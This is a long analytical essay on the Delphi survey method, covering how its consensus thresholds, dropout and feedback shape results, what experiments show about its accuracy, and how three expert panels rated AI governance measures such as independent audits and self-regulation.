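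But Delphi organisers choose panellists by name, so the interval does not have that meaning for a real panel. It covers only chance variation in a random draw, not the error introduced when organisers invite the wrong people or experts refuse. The 75 per cent figure is exact for these 20 people, but the uncertainty about what AI experts in general think may be much larger than the interval suggests. The calculation is still a useful warning, because it shows that a panel of this size is too small to distinguish 70 from 80 per cent support, even if the organisers had selected it perfectly.

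### Two ways to reach a false consensus

Attrition can raise agreement above the threshold without any new supporters. If 14 of 20 panellists agree in the first round and four of the six dissenters then leave, agreement rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent (14 out of 16), above an 80 per cent threshold.

A loss of four people would be ordinary. Schifano and Niederberger found that, among the health studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19 per cent fewer panellists than the first. Readers usually can't tell whether the people who left were dissenters. Most studies did not investigate why panellists left, although Girón and colleagues attributed their losses to workload and scheduling.

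Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round scores of those who stayed with those of the people who dropped out, as was planned for one of the newborn surveys (*Development of a core outcome set*). They can also carry forward each absent panellist's last rating, which in the example brings agreement back to 70 per cent. Continuing to invite people who miss a round also helps. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger cite, 61 per cent responded when the organisers invited everyone to every round, compared with 46 per cent when they invited only those who had answered the previous one.

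A second kind of false consensus comes from choosing which ratings count as agreement based on the panel's responses. For example, a rule for a five-point scale might declare consensus if at least 60 per cent of the panel falls within any one of the four pairs of neighbouring points (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5). A European panel on AI policy, described later, also combined neighbouring points.

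If 20 people pick their answers at random, each has a two in five chance of landing on a given pair. Consensus needs at least 12 of them there, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 12 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. The result is about 5.7 per cent. With four pairs to choose from, the chance that at least one of them qualifies is at most four times as large, or about 23 per cent. The exact figure is nearer 21 per cent, because a large group of 2s, for example, can push two overlapping pairs over the line together. A survey of 30 statements answered entirely at random would therefore report consensus on about six.

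This shows how easily the rule can be met, but it doesn't estimate how many published results are spurious, because experts don't answer at random. Some of the pairs are also hard to interpret. If most of a panel chose 3 or 4, the "consensus" would combine people who support a policy with people who took no position on it. Organisers can avoid both problems by naming the pair in advance, normally 4 and 5, and setting a higher threshold. At 70 per cent, the chance that random answers from 20 people would reach the threshold for one given pair falls to about 0.6 per cent.

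### Reporting guidelines

Several guidelines now cover what organisers should disclose. Under CREDES, a checklist that originated in palliative care in 2017, organisers should set a consensus criterion in advance unless the study is exploratory. According to the checklist as reprinted in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, they should also state what will happen to each item in the next round, what threshold will end the process, and what they will do if the panel does or does not agree. The checklist does not prescribe a particular percentage.

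DELPHISTAR, a 2024 guideline, covers the health and social sciences more broadly. Its developers wrote it using a Delphi survey, described in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*. They invited 1,072 Delphi experts, of whom 91 completed the first round, and kept the items that at least 75 per cent rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. ACCORD, another guideline, covers consensus methods in general. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*, a review done to prepare ACCORD, found 18 earlier works on the subject, most of which said that reporting needed to improve.

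These guidelines have yet to show much effect. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a 2025 review of 86 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, rated only three of them as good for completeness against DELPHISTAR. Many of the studies were probably finished before the guideline existed, so this reflects past habits more than disregard for the guideline. Most of the 86 stated their consensus rule but often left out how the organisers selected the panel, what feedback they gave it and why they stopped.

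## Experiments comparing Delphi with meetings and simple averages

A panel can pass any of the consensus thresholds in the previous section and still be wrong. To test whether a Delphi survey makes answers more accurate, experimenters have to ask questions whose answers they can check, which rules out most policy statements. They usually compare the panel's last-round answer with the answer a similar group reaches in an ordinary meeting, or with the average of the answers people gave before any exchange. Collecting that average takes only one round, so a Delphi survey has to be more accurate to justify its extra rounds. This is difficult because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out in the average.

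### Dalkey's almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey and his RAND colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions taken from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to estimate them. They gave about 13,000 answers.

Two of the experiments compared questionnaires with discussion. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire, and the groups swapped methods so that differences in ability would not bias the comparison. In the discussions, each group picked a leader at random, listed what its members knew, worked out several routes to an answer and tried to agree on one. The students completed the questionnaires in separate cubicles over four rounds.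 The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to questionnaires would occur about 13 per cent of the time. Dalkey's main analysis found no significant difference between the methods, but a comparison of ranks did find one.

In the other experiment, 23 people estimated alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and estimated a third time. The feedback improved the median on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4, while the discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. These results may understate the value of discussion, which always came last, when the feedback had perhaps already corrected the easiest errors.

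Dalkey also described a study by Campbell, who asked graduate students to forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked, including by talking, were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had all the groups meet to discuss a few of the indices. Discussion worsened seven of the nine answers from the former Delphi groups but improved six of the nine from the others. Nine answers from each type of group is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that the value of a meeting depends on what its members have already exchanged.

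Dalkey had much more data on the effect of feedback. He compared the median before and after feedback 220 times across eleven groups. It became more accurate in 89 cases, stayed the same in 80 and became less accurate in 51. Losses did not outnumber gains in any group. A second round was therefore more likely to help than to harm, but it improved the median in only 40 per cent of cases, and the gains were small compared with how far the individual answers had converged.

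### Thirty years of comparisons

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured methods.

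The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is stronger than the evidence that it beats meetings. Excluding ties, if Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1 per cent of the time. If it were no better than a meeting, it would win at least five of six about 11 per cent of the time. Counting wins also gives every study the same weight, regardless of its size or the margin of the win. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, points out that validation studies were few and often left out important conditions.

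When Delphi beats a simple average, the Delphi method itself may also have contributed little. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so almost any exchange of views might help when most people are wrong in the same direction. Sniezek (1989), in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, tested Delphi and three other group techniques on sales forecasts where individuals' own forecasts were biased. All four techniques beat the average of those forecasts, including one in which the group chose a member to answer for everybody. According to Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, the participants were four groups of five undergraduates who predicted sales at a campus store.

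### Delphi, two kinds of meeting and a betting market

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, re-examined the tally of studies comparing Delphi with meetings. They excluded two studies that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced Delphi's lead to three studies to one. They then ran their own, larger comparison.

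The researchers randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members, and 11 groups used each method. Every group answered ten questions whose answers were percentages. For example, they had to estimate the percentage of Americans who were 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1 per cent in 1900.

The students in ordinary meetings talked freely and agreed on an estimate. Others used the nominal group technique, a structured meeting in which people write down their estimates alone, discuss them, then write final estimates alone. The Delphi students sat at computers behind partitions. After the first round they saw everyone's estimates and comments, then answered once more. The remaining students used a prediction market, in which people buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the correct answer, and the last price serves as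 the group's estimate. They traded with play money and could not explain their trades to one another.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Significantly better than meetings | Significantly worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 questions | None |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 question | 1 question |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | None | 3 questions |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

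Across all ten questions, the four methods did not differ statistically significantly. With only 11 groups per method, this is weak evidence that they are equally good. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculated that experimenters would need 60 Delphi groups of each size to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference between two sizes. By that standard, nearly all experiments that use the group as the unit of analysis are too small, so findings of "no difference" and of small advantages for one method both warrant caution.

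Only Delphi's overall improvement on the mean of the first answers was significant. But Graefe and Armstrong compared that mean with the median of the final answers. One wild guess can shift a mean much more than a median, so the switch from mean to median may account for some of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, since the nominal groups' answers were compared in the same way and their improvement was not significant.

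Earlier comparisons of nominal groups and Delphi had also been largely inconclusive. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that nominal groups were more accurate, but two later teams found no difference. Graefe's thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which prediction markets and Delphi did equally well.

The students' opinions of the methods did not closely match the methods' accuracy. They rated nominal groups highest on almost everything, including satisfaction and effectiveness. Ordinary meetings mostly came second, Delphi third and markets last, though Delphi students felt freer to participate than those in ordinary meetings. Delphi students also noticed the most disagreement, yet were the most confident in their group's answers. Students in ordinary meetings thought they had cooperated well but had the least confidence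 in the result. Graefe and Armstrong suggested that these students knew their group had not brought out everything its members could contribute. The researchers also thought visible disagreement could be useful because it alerts decision-makers to uncertainty.

### How moving towards the group can improve an answer

Panellists can improve on their first answers only if some of them change their minds, so it matters who does. Dalkey called students who kept their first estimate "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". Students were more likely to change their estimate the further it was from the median. The holdouts therefore tended to be near the median, and their first estimates tended to be more accurate than the swingers'.

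Suppose that six of ten students keep their initial estimates, which average 120, and that the other four start with an average of 220. The group's average is 160. After seeing this figure, the four move halfway towards it, to an average of 190, and the group's average falls to 148. The same revisions make the group more accurate if the true answer is 100 but less accurate if it is 220.

Supporters of repeating the questions usually argue that less informed panellists move more than well-informed ones, while critics usually object that people merely drift towards the majority. Both are true in this example. The panellists who change their answers (swingers) consider no evidence and follow the group, yet the group's answer improves if those who keep theirs (holdouts) know more. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. The gain also depends on knowledgeable panellists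 being more likely to keep their answers, which may not be true of a panel whose firmest members are merely the most stubborn.

Dalkey found signs that the swingers did more than drift towards the group's average. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before feedback and on 125 afterwards. Drift alone would have left the holdouts ahead wherever they had been ahead before. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth also moved more. Dalkey compared the two effects to physical forces, a "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the true answer.

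In the first round, questions with more widely spread answers had larger average errors, so agreement was a reasonable guide to accuracy. Feedback then narrowed the spread by much more than it reduced the error, so the same degree of agreement went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. A consensus threshold does not distinguish between agreement that panellists reached independently and agreement that they reached after seeing the median.

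### Testing the pull of the majority

To isolate the effect of feedback, Dalkey asked two groups the same questions again without giving them any. In the group that answered again after 24 hours, the median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. In the group that waited half an hour, it improved on four and worsened on seven. In a comparison group that received feedback, it improved on eight and worsened on five. Answers in the earlier RAND exercise converged even without feedback, so rethinking may narrow the range of answers without making them more accurate. Dalkey wrote that both of the groups without feedback improved once they received it in a third round, but his figures show this only for the group that had waited half an hour. The group that had waited a day improved on six questions and worsened on six.

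A second approach is to vary what the feedback contains. If people change their answers because of good arguments, giving them reasons should produce better changes than giving them only a median. Dalkey asked students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the group to write down their reasons, and he gave the whole group a summary before the third round. Their answers were no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only medians and quartiles. In a 1996 forecasting experiment by Rowe and Wright, however, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received only a median, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

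The difference may lie in what the reasons contained. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little to offer except more guesses, and Dalkey thought that adding opinion to opinion would quickly stop being useful. He had not tested feedback that contained hard information. A policy panellist who knows how long a safety audit takes could supply such information, provided the organisers' summary keeps the figure.

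Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, found that when people forecast the results of Australian rules football matches, those who were less confident than the others were more likely to change their minds. This helps if confident people know more, but they often don't. When Dalkey asked students to rate their own confidence or competence, the correlation with accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 between groups. Students who rated themselves highly were never more accurate, as a subgroup, than the whole group. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, a review of social psychology research, add that a confident answer may signal status instead of expertise. This also applies to written rationales, since a reader can often recognise an assured tone without knowing who wrote the text.

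The 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues separated the influence of the majority from that of the truth more directly. They asked 252 people recruited online for yes-or-no forecasts on ten questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence. The experimenters then showed each participant 6 to 18 answers with reasons, collected beforehand from other people and selected so that two-thirds opposed the participant's own answer. Participants could then revise their forecasts.

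People revised few of their answers, only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most change. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so there was no net gain in accuracy. Unlike in the football study, people with low initial confidence were no more likely to change their answers, but people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were.

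The result counts against the simplest account of conformity, in which people give in to a majority whenever they see one. The lack of a net gain is weaker evidence against Delphi than it seems. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at first, and the experimenters showed each of them a majority for the wrong answer. In a real panel, they would have seen a majority for the right one. More of the initial answers were also right than wrong. If 65 of 100 people start out right and five switch in each direction, about 8 per cent of those who were right have changed, compared with 14 per cent of those who were wrong. Equal numbers of good and bad changes may therefore mean that the people who were wrong changed their answers more readily, as the argument for repetition requires.

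Bolger and colleagues noted that panellists in real Delphi surveys change their answers much more often than participants in their experiment did. Those participants had to choose between yes and no, whereas a panellist with a nine-point scale can shift slightly towards the majority by moving from 5 to 6. It is hard to tell whether such a small step reflects a better argument or politeness. In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) thought that organisations used Delphi too little, but accepted that its format may lead to conformity through group pressure.

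### Sackman's critique

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), the harshest attack on the method, came from inside RAND. Sackman judged Delphi by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and for experiments on human subjects, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, in principle and probably in practice. He objected to how loosely organisers chose experts and wrote questions, and thought much of the consensus came from pressure to conform. He wanted organisers to stop using Delphi, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking, until experiments had shown it to be sound.

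In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to replies to Sackman's critique. Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions. Joseph Coates's *In Defense of Delphi* argued that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was valuable for seeking wise collective judgement, not for producing scientific data. Peter Goldschmidt's *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?* conceded that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that critics should not confuse bad applications with the method itself.

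Later experiments support some of Sackman's charges more than others. His charge that Delphi was "unvalidated" was too strong even in 1974, since Dalkey had published his results five years earlier, and Delphi's 12-to-2 record against simple averages makes the charge harder to defend now. But the validation covers a narrow range of tasks. Sackman also wanted organisers to replace Delphi with better questionnaire techniques, but no method in these experiments is clearly good enough to replace it, although nominal groups come closest.

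The charge that Delphi is unreliable has not been settled. Dalkey tested reliability by drawing pairs of groups at random from his students' answers and comparing their medians on twenty questions. The larger the groups, the more closely their medians matched. But Dalkey warned that small advisory groups are probably never a random sample of the available experts, so his result is weak evidence of whether a second policy panel would reach the same conclusions.

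The evidence for conformity is the strongest support for Sackman's criticism. In Dalkey's own data, panellists' estimates moved more strongly towards the median than towards the true answer, and agreement predicted accuracy less well after feedback. However, the median still improved more often than it worsened, and Bolger and colleagues' participants mostly ignored the majority. Sackman was right to distrust the amount of consensus that a Delphi survey produces, but this doesn't mean that the panel's final answer is worse than its first.

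Goldschmidt's distinction between the method and its applications is fair, and Rowe and Wright used a similar one to defend Delphi. They noted that laboratory versions often differ from the original design in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback, and argued that a survey run to the ideal specification might do better. This is plausible but largely untested. The reviews of health research in the previous section also show that many published surveys leave out basic details, so Sackman's complaints about practice still apply. RAND has since published guidance on Delphi panels, including how to justify using the method and decide who is eligible for a panel.

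Organisers who accept Coates's defence can present a survey as a careful record of what informed people think after considering one another's views, but they can't treat 75 per cent agreement as evidence that a policy will work.

### From facts to "should"

The invented audit statement in the first section contains or implies several kinds of claim. Somebody could eventually check whether an independent audit would delay the release of an AI model by more than three months. Whether there will be enough qualified auditors in two years is a forecast, and much of what panellists mean by "feasible" depends on forecasts like it. The experiments give some reason to expect a second round to improve answers to such questions, provided the better-informed panellists do not abandon their views. But an answer about whether companies *should* have to pass an audit cannot be scored against the facts.

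The experiments can't show whether a panel has improved if four panellists move from opposing compulsory audits to supporting them. The argument for repeating rounds assumes that panellists who keep their answers are closer to the truth on average. On a question of values, those panellists may instead care more about the issue or work for an organisation with a fixed position, and the panellists who change their answers may have the least at stake.

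Dalkey recognised that his experiments used only factual questions, although organisers were already using Delphi to set the goals of companies and public bodies. He suggested that a group's value judgements could be treated as estimates of a "correct" answer if individual judgements were not scattered arbitrarily, if they converged after feedback, and if similar groups reached similar results. Checking these conditions can expose answers that are little better than random, but it can't establish that a judgement is right. Two panels of AI company staff might meet all three conditions when rating a rule that would cost their employers money, because they share an interest.

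He also mentioned some evidence that people's personal value judgements converge very little after feedback. If so, panellists who converge strongly on a policy statement may have treated it partly as a factual question and learned something relevant, or they may have given way to the group. Asking them to rate the main factual claims separately would help to distinguish learning from giving way. If support for audits rises after the panel lowers its estimate of the delay they would cause, a change of belief is a likely explanation. The organisers need to look for another explanation if support rises but the estimate stays the same.

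Even for factual claims, the experiments differ considerably from a policy panel. Dalkey's students were most accurate when they had about thirty seconds per question, but he did not expect this to hold for more complex estimates. Graefe and Armstrong's students drew on much the same general knowledge, and none of them was another's boss. The researchers expected structured methods to have a larger advantage where people hold different information, and meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. A panel of regulators, engineers and company lawyers has both features, so these experiments may understate how much Delphi can improve their forecasts.

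Organisers can at least publish the first-round ratings next to the final ones. Readers can then see how much of the support came only after feedback and ask what in the rationales might have justified it.

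## Delphi studies that rate AI policy options

Readers can't mark a policy rating right or wrong, as Dalkey could with a guess about African telephones, but they can compare it with other panels' ratings and with what governments did next. Three surveys on AI allow both comparisons. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts in a single round what the leading AI companies should do. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, which maps disagreements, on European AI policy. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi survey for RAND on how US law and policy might prevent an AI catastrophe.

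| | Schuett and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues | Romanosky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the survey | April to May 2023 | April to June 2024 | January to February 2025 |
| Rounds | One | Two | Three |
| Experts | 51 | 29 (22, then 19) | 24 |
| What they rated | 50 practices for AI companies | Statements about AI policy, mainly in the EU | 11 kinds of legal and policy measure |
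| What the organisers wanted to know | Should companies do this? | Is it desirable, likely or important? | Is it desirable and feasible, and would it make a catastrophe less likely? |

The 2023 survey and the RAND study produced nearly opposite results on independent audits. In 2023, 98 per cent of the experts agreed that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before releasing them. Less than two years later, RAND's panel placed mandatory audits among the least promising options. Expert opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys also differed in their wording, their panels and the question they asked.

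### One round in 2023

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. They wrote 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AI able to match people at most mental tasks. Participants rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know". The median response took 11 minutes, or at most about 15 seconds per statement.

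On average, 85 per cent of respondents supported each practice, and only one of the 50 practices failed to win a majority. Opposition was highest, at 16 per cent, to the idea that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called this "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted a broad list that others could make specific.

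The statement "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models," for example, does not specify who chooses the auditor or whether a company may release a model that fails. It also gives no date, and Schuett and colleagues accepted that some participants may have read "should" as meaning now and others as in several years' time.

More rounds could have shown what participants were agreeing to, though they could hardly have raised agreement above 98 per cent. The survey did not ask for reasons, so a second round could have collected them and then split the audit statement into versions with a voluntary or compulsory audit, or with an auditor chosen by the company or by the state. Some of these versions would probably have had less support. A second round could also have explained terms that participants did not know. A quarter answered "I don't know" to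 a statement about enterprise risk management, an approach to managing risk across a whole organisation, and Schuett and colleagues concluded that they should have described it better. Participants also suggested 50 further practices, including protection for whistleblowers, but the rest of the panel had no chance to rate them.

### A Policy Delphi without the usual feedback

Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, then invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire. Ten of them left before the second, and the organisers added seven newcomers to widen the range of views, so 19 people answered the second questionnaire and 12 answered both. Two panellists in the first round and one in the second came from industry, and none of these three took part in both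 rounds.

The organisers also departed from the usual Delphi procedure between rounds. They mentioned some general findings from the first round in the second questionnaire, but did not show the panel the full results or ask anyone to rate the same statements again. The first questionnaire mostly asked what was likely and desirable, while the second asked about specific policies. Ojanen and colleagues explained that they had too much material to return, that newcomers could not have refined answers they had never given, and that they wanted a range of options instead of a consensus.

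This makes the study closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi survey in the sense used so far. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind, or whether an argument withstood criticism from the other side, which Turoff considered the main task of a Policy Delphi. But panellists never saw the group's median, so the pressure Sackman complained about contributed little to their agreement.

In the second round, the panel strongly agreed that enforcement was important. Of the 18 panellists who answered the question, 15 said it was important for the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, and national authorities to have sufficient resources so that the AI Act could keep up with new technology, and 12 of those chose "very important". The panel gave lower ratings to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and to a "technology neutral" definition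 of AI, although the EU relies on both to keep its law up to date. One panellist wrote that "Regulation will not solve anything on its own" and asked for competent authorities.

The panel also rejected the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, with 80 per cent disagreeing. The exact figure is slightly uncertain because the published percentages fit 16 of 20 answers, while the mean and standard deviation in the appendix fit 15 of 19, or 79 per cent. One calculation may have included an incomplete questionnaire. Ojanen and colleagues labelled this a high consensus, though their stated rule requires a value *above* 80 per cent.

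Opposition to the statement on self-regulation was broad, but what the panellists objected to is less clear. The statement described self-regulation as working "through standardization, conformity assessments and code of practices". Yet 10 of 18 panellists called standardisation with industry important for keeping the AI Act up to date, and the panel gave technical standards the highest average rating of five possible forums for global cooperation. They seem to have objected more to leaving companies in charge than to standards. Splitting the statement into separate items, as Turoff advised for compound statements, would have helped clarify this.

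### What the panel wanted and what it expected

In the first round, panellists rated eight statements about the future twice, once for desirability and once for probability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
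| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and investors away | 1.86 | 2.64 |
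| AI develops too fast for governments, leaving gaps in regulation | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues use the term "desirability-probability gap" for their panel's tendency to rate what it wanted as less likely than what it feared. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 automation panel, by contrast, mostly rated the measures it found desirable as likely.

The ratings show a gap between desirability and probability, but it is smaller than implied by the paper's conclusion that experts saw the most desirable interventions as the most improbable. The median probability rating for each of the first six statements was 3, the neutral answer. Six panellists thought global governance was likely, eight thought it unlikely and eight were neutral. Of those first six statements, the one about restricting large models had the lowest average probability and was also the least desired.

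The wording of the statements may also explain some of the gap. The organisers asked about "robust" global instruments and a "powerful" agency, and strong adjectives like these usually make a good thing both more attractive and less likely. The gap might have been much smaller if they had simply asked about a new treaty.

Probability also differs from feasibility, though Ojanen and colleagues use the two terms together. A citizen panel is easy to set up, and several governments have done it. If experts think the EU won't create one for AI, they probably doubt its willingness more than its ability. Readers who want to change the outcome need to know which of the two the experts doubt.

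The panel's ranking of five aims for AI governance adds little on this point, because the panellists had practically no common order. The rank totals for the 21 panellists ran only from 59 to 66, when random rankings would give about 63 each. Kendall's W, the measure of shared order described earlier, is 0.006. Citizen participation came last, and Ojanen and colleagues suggested that doubts about its feasibility might explain this, but the differences between the totals are too small to need an explanation.

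### A high consensus with fewer votes than none

Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding up the percentages of answers at the two neighbouring points on the scale that together held the most. They called consensus high above 80 per cent, medium above 70 and low above 60. Choosing the pair after the answers are in makes a 60 per cent threshold fairly easy to reach, as the earlier calculation for 20 random answers showed, and it also produced some odd consensus labels.

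For the statement that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large models, the label was "High: neutral to unlikely (82%)". The published figures imply that one panellist answered "very unlikely", nine "unlikely", nine "neutral", two "likely" and one "very likely", so only 10 of the 22 (45 per cent) thought restrictions unlikely. The 82 per cent combines the nine "unlikely" and nine "neutral" answers. The paper's text goes further than the label, reporting that experts thought it rather unlikely that *governments* would restrict models. The statement did not mention governments, and a company can also hold back a model.

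In the second round, 11 of 19 panellists (58 per cent) agreed that the EU should regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI, "instead of merely focusing" on how people use it. Four disagreed. The statement was labelled "None", though the text refers to "relative agreement".

| | Large models will face severe restrictions | The EU should regulate AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
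| Panellists on the more popular side | 10 of 22 (45%), "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | 11 of 19 (58%), "agree" or "strongly agree" |
| Neutral | 9 | 4 |
| Panellists on the other side | 3 | 4 |
| Label | High consensus | No consensus |

The infrastructure statement had the larger share of answers on one side but got the weaker label. Neither statement would have reached 60 per cent if only answers on the same side of neutral had counted. One more supporter would have lifted the infrastructure statement to 63 per cent, enough for a low consensus. The text's phrase "relative agreement" fairly describes a majority of 11 to 4 and is more informative than the label.

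The wording of the infrastructure statement may also have reduced its support. Some panellists may have objected to the word "instead" because they wanted to regulate both chips and uses. When the organisers asked which stages of the AI life cycle the EU should prioritise in regulation, 73 per cent of the panel called infrastructure and computing power important, and it ranked first of the five stages.

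### Why RAND's panel preferred voluntary measures

RAND's 24 panellists, all based in the United States, considered 11 categories of measures that might encourage people to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as a large cyberattack, a bioweapon or a loss of human control over AI. Romanosky and colleagues report that the panel rated most categories as uncertain in desirability and feasibility. It gave its best ratings to voluntary safety standards and to incentives to find and disclose risks. It was least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors.

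Much of this order probably follows from the panel's view that comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. A national mandate needs federal action, but companies can adopt a standard or reward people who report dangerous flaws without it. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that do not need federal involvement. They suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action for testing a company's systems.

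A measure can be "promising" because it would work well or because it is likely to be adopted. Suppose, with invented figures, that compulsory audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30 per cent but have a one in ten chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by only 5 per cent but have an eight in ten chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 3 per cent for audits and 4 per cent for voluntary standards, so the standards rank higher even though they are less effective. If the chance of an audit law doubled to two in ten, the expected reduction from audits would rise to 6 per cent and they would rank first, even if opinions of how well each measure works stayed the same.

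This also explains how RAND's result can be consistent with much more favourable ones. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), another expert survey, outside audits before release were one of the three measures that stood out among 27. More than 60 per cent of the experts rated them effective in each of four risk areas. Those experts were judging whether measures were *technically* feasible, and an expert could consistently believe that auditors are able to examine a model and that Congress will not require it.

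Giving such ratings to politicians is somewhat circular. If a member of Congress reads that 24 experts think Congress is unlikely to act, and drops an audit bill as a result, the forecast has helped cause the inaction it predicted. This is less of a problem when advising a company or a state legislature, since neither controls what the federal government does.

Over the three rounds, RAND's panellists became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Donald Trump's return to the presidency on 20 January 2025, and his revocation of his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day, may partly explain the change. Panellists may also have learned of obstacles from one another, like the panels Turoff observed, which discovered that a question was harder than they had thought. Alternatively, the optimists may have dropped out or given way to the majority.

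If events in Washington caused the decline in feasibility ratings, ratings should have dropped most for measures that need the federal government, and much less for voluntary standards. If the panellists' exchange of reasons caused it, ratings should have dropped most for the measures they raised objections to, regardless of who would have to carry them out. A test of either explanation has to use only people who answered every round.

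### Who is on the panel

The European panel rejected self-regulation, while the American panel rated voluntary standards among its best options. These results conflict less than they seem to. The Europeans were judging what EU policy should rely on after the EU had already agreed on a binding law, whereas the Americans were judging what might help in a country where they expected no such law. But the panels also had different kinds of members, and the European one included hardly anyone from the companies the rules would bind.

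Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced greater faith in regulation. If ten more company employees had answered and all had defended self-regulation, the share rejecting it would have fallen from 16 of 20 (80 per cent) to 16 of 30 (53 per cent), which would not have counted as consensus under the study's rule. Company employees would not all have voted the same way, so this is close to the worst case.

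Policymakers also have interests that could affect their ratings. The organisers recruited some of their experts from the European Commission department that houses the AI Office, and the panel rated money and staff for the AI Office and its national counterparts above five other ways of keeping the AI Act up to date. This finding holds up well without the policymakers' ratings, however. In the second round, 15 respondents called those resources important. Even if all five policymakers were among them, so were 10 of the other 13 respondents.

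About half of the participants in the 2023 survey worked at AI companies, and they rated safety measures more favourably on average than the others did. On a scale from −2 to 2, their mean rating was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Many of the statements described things that some of the companies already did, such as testing by outside "red teams" who try to make a model misbehave, and it's easier to endorse a practice that your employer has adopted.

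Company staff were less supportive when a statement involved the state. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the statement that companies should notify a government before deploying a powerful model, while academics gave it 1.5 and civil society 1.0. They also gave less support than others to pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). So adding company employees to a panel might raise its support for voluntary audits and lower its support for compulsory ones.

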